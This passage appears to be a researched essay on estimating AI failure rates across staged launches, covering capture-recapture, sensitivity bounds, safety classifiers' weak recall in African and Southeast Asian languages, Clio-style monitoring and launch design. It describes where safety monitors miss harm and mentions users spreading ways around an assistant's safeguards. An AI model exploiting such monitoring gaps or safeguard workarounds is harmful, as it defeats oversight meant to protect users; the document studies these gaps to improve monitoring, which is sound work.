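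Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If one list came from American newspapers and the other from Kenyan radio, they might share only two incidents, and the formula would give 1,200 failures. Someone who knows only the three counts can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. In Lum and Ball's experience, lists usually overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low.

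The usual advice for capture–recapture studies is to use at least three sources. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* repeats this advice because the French hospital doctors whose diagnoses go into one database often also report cases to the others. Only one of the capture–recapture studies it reviewed had used three sources.

The kind of source matters more than the number of sources. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on AI agents whose actions were known exactly. With only two logs that tended to lose records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 10 of 277 runs. With a separate record of what the agents had changed by the end, it did so in 269. For AI incidents, the separate record would be something like hospital files or a survey of users,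 which do not depend on a journalist hearing of the case.

Random sampling solves the problem of dependence because being on an existing list can't affect who is chosen. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, combine an existing list, however skewed, with a random sample of the whole population. They used this method to estimate how many breast cancer patients in Atlanta had relapsed, adding a review of 200 randomly chosen patients' records to the hospitals' own reports.

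A provider could do this with its logs. Suppose users have complained about 60 failures, and reviewers then check a random 10% of all conversations and find 14 failures that nobody had complained about. Scaling up those 14 gives about 140, so the total is again 200. This works only if the reviewers can recognise a failure from the conversation, which is harder if the harm happened after the conversation ended.

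Even a perfect estimate of the recorded share in the first market would leave x unknown, and the recorded share may be quite different among Swahili speakers.

### Newer versions, changing users and unmeasured differences

Reweighting changes how much each group counts but doesn't correct for differences within a group. Degtiar and Rose therefore also require that the study and target populations receive the same version of the treatment. Staged launches routinely break this condition because the provider keeps changing the product while later markets wait.

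Suppose English speakers in the first market had 10 failures per million uses with the old version, and English speakers in the second market, who have only had the new version, also have 10. The two markets would look equally safe.

| Failures per million English uses | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| First market | 10 | 5 |
| Second market | never available | 10 |

The new version fails only 5 times per million in the first market, half its rate in the second. Comparing the first market's early record with the second market's record mixes the effect of place with the effect of version, and in this example the two cancel out. The provider can separate them by comparing both markets over the same weeks, when both have the new version. Outsiders usually can't, because public incident records seldom include usage figures for each version and country.

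Failure rates can change a lot between versions of a product. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the rate of undesired responses about suicide and self-harm fell from about 60% for ChatGPT's default model until July 2025 to 20% in August and September and 8% from October. A country that first got ChatGPT that October would have looked far safer than one that had it in 2024, even with identical users. These estimates rely on simplifying assumptions, and updates can also make a product worse, but adjusting for age or language could not account for a fall of that size.

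Users, shops and banks also change. Users in a first market learn which answers to distrust, and those in a later market may learn this from them or have to start again. An agent that asks for refunds might do well while few customers have one, but badly once shops have rewritten their rules to handle thousands of such agents. Degtiar and Rose's conditions also exclude this, since they require that a person's outcome not depend on how many others take part.

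Deliberate misuse is even harder to project. If someone in the first market finds a way around the assistant's safeguards and posts it online, users in the second market can try it on the first day. The early record includes months before anyone knew of the method. The provider may also have blocked it before the second launch. Mengesha and colleagues found that their method of comparing harm with exposure worked poorly for intentional harms, because attackers do not disclose what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported. They did not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

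Even without new versions or attackers, groups that look alike in the data can differ in ways that nobody measured. Allcott's reweighted forecast of energy savings, for example, was too high by a third. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) looked for the same problem in 680 psychology studies from 65 sites, where researchers had tried to run the same experiments in the same way. The paper used each site's result to predict the result at another site, adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education and political views.

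The adjusted 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time. They sometimes did worse than unadjusted intervals, because adjusting made the predictions look more certain without removing the real differences. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which differences in people's recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the gaps between sites. These are poor results for reweighting, given that the sites were meant to be alike, unlike providers' launch markets.

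### Bounds instead of a single figure

An analyst who can't estimate x can still do a sensitivity analysis, varying x over a plausible range and reporting how the target rate changes.

| Assumption about Swahili | x | Target rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never fails | 0 | 12 |
| Same as English | 10 | 16 |
| Same as Spanish | 30 | 24 |
| Three times the Spanish rate | 90 | 48 |
| Highest rate a clean pilot of 10,000 uses leaves open | 300 | 132 |

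In the first row, the assistant never fails in Swahili, but the target rate is still 12, above the early rate of 11. If the English and Spanish rates hold elsewhere, a provider that advertised 11 failures per million to the whole target population would be wrong whatever x is.

The same approach works for unrecorded failures. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) proposes setting limits on how dependent the lists could be, instead of assuming independence. Dependence is usually measured by an odds ratio, which is 1 for independent lists and 2 if the odds of being on the second list are twice as high for incidents on the first list as for other incidents. In the example with 60, 40 and 12 incidents, the estimated number missing from both lists is 112 times the odds ratio. If the analyst thinks the ratio is between 1 and 3, the estimated total number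 of incidents is between 200 and 424, before allowing for chance. For comparison, Lum and Ball's total of about 10,000 police killings implies a ratio of roughly 2.4.

*A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model* (Andridge, Song and West, 2025) offers a way to account for unmeasured differences between places. The method varies two quantities within limits to show how far a trial's result could shift if unrecorded factors affected both who took part and how they responded. It needs only summary figures about the target population, so a provider could in principle use it for a country where it has census data but no users. The provider would still need a characteristic that its early users and the new population have in common.

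An obvious complaint about bounds is that they are often too wide to be useful. An answer of "between 12 and 612" does not seem to help a regulator decide whether to allow a launch. Without a pilot, the range is much wider still, because x could be anything up to a million per million. Jin and colleagues make a similar complaint, having found that worst-case bounds contained the true results in their data but were far too wide.

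Their compromise is to use the measured differences between sites to limit how large the unmeasured ones could be. Across the psychology sites, the unmeasured differences were usually no larger than the measured ones once both were on a common scale, and the resulting intervals were reliable and much shorter. This is promising for comparing, say, Ireland with the United States. But Jin and colleagues restrict the method to sites that differ through many small accidents, and warn against using it where the recruitment method has changed, as when one study has students and the next has middle-aged adults. A provider that leaves out a whole region because of its laws has chosen its early users deliberately, so the compromise may not hold for staged launches.

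The better reply to the complaint is that narrowing an estimate by assumption doesn't make it more informative. The analyst who reported 20 failures per million knew no more about failures in Swahili than the one who reported 12 + 0.4x. Pearl and Bareinboim write that researchers tend to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A sensitivity analysis makes the assumption public, so a Swahili-speaking doctor who thinks three times the Spanish rate is too optimistic can say so.

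Bounds can also settle a decision, or at least show what evidence it needs. If a regulator would accept up to 50 failures per million, x must be no higher than 95. By the rule of three, the provider needs about 32,000 independent Swahili uses with no failures to show that, or about 160,000 if only a fifth of failures are recorded. The regulator can therefore say that a pilot of 10,000 uses is too small before it starts. If the regulator's limit were 11 per million, no Swahili pilot would be large enough, and the provider would have to reduce its failures in English or Spanish first.

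Sometimes the range is too wide to justify giving a figure. Mengesha and colleagues decline to estimate a quantity if experts' plausible range for it spans more than a factor of 100, and they report that as a finding. A range of 5 to 1,000 for x, for example, would be too wide under this rule.

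## What can monitoring after launch correct?

Post-deployment monitoring, the collection of evidence about a system's behaviour and effects after launch, lets the provider measure exposure, estimate the failure rate and record a larger share of failures. But it covers only people who have the system. If a system has launched only in the United States, even perfect monitoring there would leave the failure rate among Swahili speakers in Kenya unknown. Closing that gap depends on how the provider designs the launch.

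| Method | What it mainly improves | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | Recorded share | Failures that users don't notice |
| Automated classifiers | Recorded share | Failures in languages they handle badly |
| Privacy-preserving analysis | Exposure, by language and topic | Rare events and small groups |
| Sampled review by native speakers | Estimate of the failure rate | Rare failures |
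| Follow-up outside the product | Recorded share of later harm | People nobody can reach |

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), catalogues the difficulties of this monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that there is no agreement on what to measure, that incident monitoring depends on news coverage, and that organisations often can't tell whether their users are children or doctors. Human reviewers may also fail to keep up when a provider adds users or locations quickly, a barrier that applies directly to staged launches. The catalogue collects practitioners' views, so it can't show how common each problem is.

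### User reports set a minimum

User reports cost little to collect and can reveal a failure that nobody thought to look for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling people's reports about an AI system and using them to evaluate it, modeled on the American reporting systems for vaccines and aviation. But users won't report a wrong answer they believe, such as that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. One participant in the NIST workshops also expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy users to respond.

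Such a skewed sample can't be used to estimate how often a system fails, but it can still prove that a provider has missed its own target. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) shows how this works for content moderation on a platform like Meta's. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and has promised that at most 3% of removals will be wrong. If it later reverses 47,000 of them on appeal, then by its own standard at least 4.7% were wrong, even if the people who appealed were not typical users. The platform could have met its target only if more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes or were made purely as goodwill.

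The same reasoning works for a health assistant:

**failure rate ≥ confirmed failures / uses**

If the provider promised at most 10 failures per million uses and confirms 25 failures from reports on one million uses, it has broken the promise for those uses. Confirming only two would not show that it kept the promise, because other failures may have gone unreported. The paper is purely theoretical, but its argument requires little more than careful counting. The reports and the uses must come from the same market, language, version and period, and the provider must have set the target before it saw the results.

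### Classifiers miss more harm in some languages

A safety classifier is a program that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. It can check every conversation, so it finds failures that no user noticed, which could greatly increase the share of failures that are recorded. How many failures it finds depends on the language of the conversation.

Most tests report an F1 score from 0 to 100. It combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags).

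| Classifier | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 97.3 | 78.3 in ten African languages |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 95.1 | 52.0 in ten African languages |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 67.0 in ten African languages |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 79.5 | 76.8 in Indonesian, 56.6 in Burmese |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 42.2 | 39.4 in Indonesian, 3.1 in Burmese |

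The African results come from *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), which started from questions written by 155 health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six countries. AI models turned the questions into safety rules and conversations, and Google Translate translated these into the African languages, so translation errors may account for some of the lower scores. On the other hand, the researchers dropped Tumbuka, a language spoken in Malawi, because its translations were very poor, so the average leaves out a language that current tools serve especially badly.

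The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 26 points lower than the smaller one when both the conversation and the rules were in an African language. With the rules in English, the larger model scored 81.5. A provider that upgraded to the larger model and checked only English would see a two-point drop and miss the much larger drop in the African language.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models in English and seven languages used in Southeast Asia, with test items that native speakers wrote or verified. On a measure that covers every possible threshold for flagging, the models scored on average 5.4 to 6.1 points lower on requests in the regional languages. The average understates the drop in Tamil and Burmese, where the models did worst.

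*SEA-Guard* (2026) breaks down part of the same test by language. In Burmese, ShieldGemma 2B raised no false alarms and had an F1 of 3.1, which together mean it caught only about 1.6% of the harmful answers. A provider relying on it would see almost no failures in Burmese and could easily conclude that few had occurred.

Amazon's commercial guardrail had a similar problem in Singapore. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the same texts in four languages. It scored 66.5 in Singlish (the local form of English), 18.5 in Malay and less than 1 in Chinese and Tamil. Scores that low suggest that the version tested wasn't set up for Chinese or Tamil at all. About a fifth of the texts were designed to fool such tools, so the scores are a poor guide to everyday accuracy. But the researchers designed those texts in Singlish, so they probably don't explain the lower scores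 in the other languages.

Classifiers can also raise false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how a classifier can learn to treat a non-Latin script as a sign of danger, which would inflate the number of apparent failures in Thai or Arabic. Developers are working on these problems. *CREST* (2025), for example, trains a classifier on 13 languages to cover 100. Large providers' internal classifiers may also be better than the ones tested here, but outsiders would need performance figures for each language to know.

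The EU already requires such figures from the largest online platforms, though the rule concerns content moderation rather than chatbots. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined reports from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X gave them for only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country instead, and Pinterest gave none.

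YouTube's overall figures also show why accuracy alone is a poor measure. It reported 98.9% accuracy for user content but a recall of only 0.15%. Unless the recall figure is a mistake, the system missed nearly everything it was meant to catch. A classifier that flags almost nothing can still be highly accurate if most posts are harmless.

### How a classifier can make two groups look equal

As an invented example, suppose an assistant fails 10 times per million uses in English and 30 times per million in Swahili, and the classifier catches 90% of the English failures but 30% of the Swahili ones.

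| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million uses | 10 | 30 |
| Recall | 90% | 30% |
| Failures found per million uses | 9 | 9 |

The provider would conclude that the assistant is equally safe in both languages. It could correct this mistake by dividing each count by the classifier's recall, but it needs people who can read Swahili to measure that recall.

False alarms are a bigger problem in real logs than in tests because real failures are rare. LlamaGuard-3 8B wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless answers in both English and Burmese. At that rate, a million answers that included 10 harmful ones would produce around 74,000 false alarms. Reviewers can therefore use a classifier to select conversations to check, but they can't treat the raw number of flags as the number of failures.

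Setting the threshold to flag more cases misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms, and the best setting differs between languages. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), which studies classifiers that pass uncertain cases to people, recommends setting the threshold separately for each language and never on pooled data. When the rate of uncertain cases is high, it recommends collecting more training data rather than lowering the standard.

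### Analysing conversations that nobody reads

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's method for studying usage without having staff read people's chats. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries, drops groups with too few users, and describes the rest. In a test, it sorted 94% of nearly 20,000 artificial chats into the right topics. A run on 100,000 conversations cost less than $50.

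The method is most useful for measuring exposure, such as how many conversations in Japanese concern elderly care. A provider can't calculate a failure rate for any group without such numbers. The method can also find common problems that nobody predicted. When Anthropic first let its model Claude operate a computer, in October 2024, the company used Clio to look for unexpected misuse and adjusted its safeguards. Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

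Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unsuitable for finding a single extreme case, cannot prove that something is absent, and does not show what people did after the conversation. At the time, it also did not support analysis by geography, which comparing launch markets would require.

The system is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in over half of the conversations, more than earlier research had suggested. A company working without outside researchers might not have asked how often this happens.

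The pilot also exposed a danger in using an AI model to count failures. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic removed one set of answers from the Oxford study because a badly worded question had probably produced misleading groups. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations.

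Minimum group sizes, which protect users' privacy, also hide problems in small groups. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users per group substantially, after outside testers linked one group to a popular software project. If the minimum were 1,000 (an invented figure), a failure affecting 600 Swahili speakers who asked about malaria drugs would disappear from the results or be merged into a larger group. In 2024, Anthropic's internal safety searches did not apply these minimums, and only a few authorised staff could see the results. Its safety team could therefore notice a problem in a small group that outside researchers would miss.

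*Urania* (2025) offers a version of the method with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result. This guarantee is stronger than Clio's, but it makes smaller groups harder to describe, because their descriptions depend more on each person's data.

### Native speakers and follow-up

The most direct way to estimate a failure rate is to have people who know the language review a random sample of conversations. Their findings can also be used to estimate a classifier's recall, the share of failures it catches. But a random sample contains few examples of rare failures. Reviewers who read 10,000 conversations will find about 100 failures if one conversation in 100 goes wrong, but only about one if the rate is one in 10,000. A sensible compromise is to review everything the classifier flags, plus a random sample of what it doesn't.

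Languages that appear in few conversations need more than a proportional share of review. If 2% of conversations are in Swahili and reviewers sample 10,000 at random, they will read about 200 in Swahili. By the rule of three, finding no failures in those 200 rules out only failure rates above 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Finding none in 2,000 would lower that bound to 0.15%.

Judging some answers, such as one about warfarin, takes medical knowledge as well as fluency in the language. Native speakers also disagree about what is harmful. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, had ten people check each item in a sample covering 13 language settings, and 81.6% of the time their judgements matched the labels that AI models had assigned. In the Southeast Asian test, annotators disagreed more about cultural topics than general ones. For example, they disagreed about whether criticism of Thailand's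 royal family was safe. Assigning several reviewers to each conversation would reveal such disagreements.

Reviewers also have working hours. *FairMon* (2026), which presents a tool for tracking differences in automated decisions, found that moderation of German content in the Google Play Store was almost fully automated at weekends. If an AI provider staffed its reviews the same way, its recorded share could depend on the day of the week.

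Reviewers can't see what happened after a conversation ended. The log shows that the assistant approved the ibuprofen, but only the man, his family or his doctor knows whether he bled. Providers can ask users directly. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer spoke with people in 159 countries and 70 languages, including an American who credited Claude with helping to find the right diagnosis after nine years. But those interviews were about people's hopes and fears, not a systematic check for harm, and they reached only users who agreed to take part, so they would miss anyone who had died or stopped using the product.

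Hospital records would fill some of these gaps. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) expresses the hope that monitoring can eventually include health outcomes, but notes that separate organisations hold the necessary data. American drug regulators faced much the same problem of data split between organisations.

### What Sentinel does that waiting for reports cannot

Besides being incomplete, voluntary reports of side effects can't explain what caused them, as the trade journal BioPharm International notes. The FDA therefore also runs Sentinel, a system that searches medical records for harm instead of waiting for someone to suspect it. Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* describes a network of healthcare organisations that hold their own insurance claims and health records in a common format. A typical study might go like this:

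1. The FDA asks a question, such as whether a drug increases serious bleeding.
2. Each organisation runs the same analysis program on its own records.
3. It sends back results that do not identify patients.
4. Sentinel's operations centre combines the results.

The advantage of these records is that they exist whether or not anyone connects the drug to the harm. A pharmacy claim shows who received the drug, and a hospital record shows who bled. Together, the records also show how many patients took the drug, which voluntary reports do not. The patients' records stay where they are, which reduces the privacy risk.

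Congress ordered the Sentinel system in 2007 and required it to include data on 100 million patients, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023). The pilot reached that number in 2011, but the full system did not start until 2016. The Sentinel Initiative counts more than 250 analyses since the pilot. The FDA still uses its older tools alongside Sentinel because a search for one side effect, such as bleeding, will not find another that nobody has thought of.

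An AI version could keep most of this design. AI providers would hold the records of use, hospitals would hold the outcomes, and a trusted body would combine results for patients who had agreed. But chatbot use has no equivalent of the pharmacy claim, so when a man asks a chatbot about ibuprofen, nothing about it enters his medical record. Without a link between the two sets of records, hospitals would have to ask patients whether a chatbot had advised them, and some patients would forget or be embarrassed to say so.

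### Launches that produce evidence for other places

Four changes to a launch would help with places and groups that the first stage leaves out.

| Launch design | What it adds | Use with AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Small pilots in omitted languages | Some exposure where there was none | Local pilots exist, but mostly for other purposes |
| Random launch order among eligible places | Early places that resemble later ones | Apparently still a proposal for chatbots and agents |
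| Tests by local teams before launch | Failures that outsiders would not think of | Tried on models, rarely as a condition of launch |
| Expansion tied to exposure per group | Enough evidence about each group | Mostly a proposal |

A small pilot in an omitted language can be useful if people watch it closely. Google's eye screening in Thailand is the closest example, although its purpose was to study clinics rather than a language. OpenAI's student version of ChatGPT in Estonia adapts a product to one small country, but OpenAI has not presented it as a test of how failures there differ. A pilot meant to produce safety evidence would need to have reviewers who speak the language in place from the first day, and a way for users to report problems in that language.

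Randomising the launch order would address the problem that ruined Allcott's early forecasts of energy savings. A provider could list the cities or regions where it is ready and legally able to launch, then draw the order by lot. Public health programmes have done this, as when the Gambia introduced hepatitis B vaccination area by area in a random order in the late 1980s.

Launching in a random order also creates a fair comparison between places that have the product and places still waiting for it. If hospital admissions for bleeding rose only where the assistant had launched, that would be evidence of harm even if no patient mentioned a chatbot. The effect would have to be large to show up, though, and people in the waiting regions might already be using another chatbot. The comparison also provides no evidence about ineligible places, such as Europe if European law keeps the product out.

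Local testing before launch has progressed furthest. The joint exercise by national AI institutes used native speakers, and the questions behind UbuntuGuard came from people who know what goes wrong in their own clinics, schools and courts. But the institutes translated a common set of prompts, and UbuntuGuard used only the questions written in English, although its experts had written in seven languages. A provider could avoid both weaknesses. A team in Nairobi that wrote its own tests in Swahili and could delay the launch would have more influence than either project.

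Under the last design, the provider would expand after collecting a set amount of evidence rather than after a set time. For example, it could wait for 100,000 health conversations in each major language, instead of 90 days, and have reviewers check a fixed share of those conversations. Waymo already waits for enough miles in a city before including it in its safety comparison, but not before opening the service there.

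Agarwal and colleagues' argument about targets applies here too. Unless the provider sets the limit in advance, no result can count as a failure. They also recommend deciding beforehand how much data a check needs, so that a group with too little data counts as "uninformative rather than clean". A provider that followed this rule could not cite a few problem-free conversations in Burmese as proof of safety.

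### Does launching in stages make a system safer?

Defenders argue that staged launches prevent harm as well as produce evidence. If a fault appears when a product has one million users, the provider can fix it before the product reaches 100 million. This is a good argument, and some history supports it. Uber put two operators in each car after the death in Tempe, and a country that adopts an AI medical device late can avoid some of its early recalls.

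How much harm the first stage prevents later depends on three proportions:

**share of later failures prevented = share that also occurs in the first market × share of those found in time × share of those fixed**

Of the later failures that are common to all users, such as approving ibuprofen with warfarin, 90% might also occur among early users. If the provider finds half of these before expanding and fixes 90% of the ones it finds, it prevents about 40% of the later failures. For failures that depend on local medicines or languages, the share that also occurs among early users might be 5%, and the same effort would prevent only about 2%. These figures are invented, but they show that monitoring early users protects later ones only if the two groups are similar or the faults affect all users.

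The other two proportions can also be low. Public reports may arrive only after the next market has opened. A provider that reads its own logs can act much sooner, but it may still get the repair wrong, as Waymo did with construction zones. A repair can also create new faults. If every country receives each update on the same day, later countries no longer benefit from those faults being found elsewhere first.

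Exposing only a small number of people limits the damage, and those people don't all have to live in one country. Suppose a provider plans to serve 100 million people, 2% of whom speak Swahili, and starts with one million. About 20,000 of the first million will use Swahili if the provider picks them at random from the 100 million, but hardly any will if they all live in the United States. Random selection exposes the same number of people to the early risk, but the provider learns about many more kinds of failure.

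Safety alone is therefore a better reason to start small than to start in one country. Muse's first stage left out the EU but was not small. Starting in one place makes more sense when the system depends on local surroundings. A driverless taxi company can't spread its first hundred cars across a hundred cities and still work closely with each fire department. Some failures also occur only when there are many users in the same place, such as when thousands of agents demand refunds from the same shops.

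### Privacy law can delay a launch and then limit its monitoring

Data protection law was the main reason models were released late in Europe, and it also governs the logs a provider would use to find failures there. These effects could compound, since Europeans would get a product later, based partly on American evidence, and the provider might then learn less about how the product fails for them.

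Rao and colleagues cite legal research which found that activity logs can contain personal data that companies may not share without consent, and that promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Anthropic's pilot left out business customers. Checking whether an assistant fails one ethnic group more often would require data on ethnicity, which the GDPR protects as strictly as health data. Language is easier to study because it is visible in the conversation.

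Privacy law can be an obstacle to safety, but it can also help prevent failures. Leaking someone's medical history is itself a failure. People who expect strangers to read their questions may also leave out the embarrassing symptom that matters most, which would make the assistant's advice worse and its logs less informative.

The conflict between monitoring and privacy depends partly on how the monitoring is designed. With Sentinel, the FDA gets its answer without collecting everyone's records in one place. A provider could likewise let a small authorised team in Europe review a sample of conversations and pass on only the failure rates. Anthropic's privacy standard for sharing research data already borrows from draft European guidelines, which require that nobody can single out a person, link them to other data or infer something specific about them. It is unclear how much European law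 reduces monitoring in practice, because providers publish too little about what they monitor in each region.

### Is it fair to go first?

People in the first market encounter faults that are fixed before later users get the product. They also get the benefits first, and for a health assistant those could be considerable. An American might find the right diagnosis with its help six months before it reaches France. Whether this is fair depends largely on who benefits and who agreed to the risk.

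An adult who pays for an experimental agent knows roughly what he is buying. The woman killed by Uber's car in Tempe had not agreed to the test and gained nothing from it. The Thai patients were somewhere in between, since they had agreed to take part and would often have waited a long time for results otherwise. A pilot in a poor country would be much harder to defend if the people who tested the product could not afford the finished version.

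Users in the last countries to get an AI system aren't necessarily safer for having waited. A Swahili speaker who waits two years will benefit from fixes to faults that also affected Americans, but she will be among the first to meet the faults that occur only in Swahili. By then the provider may have moved its best reviewers to a newer product, and journalists may have lost interest in the old one, so the people who waited longest could get the least help with new failures. It would be fairer for providers to restart close monitoring for each new language or region, with local reviewers and a working way to complain.
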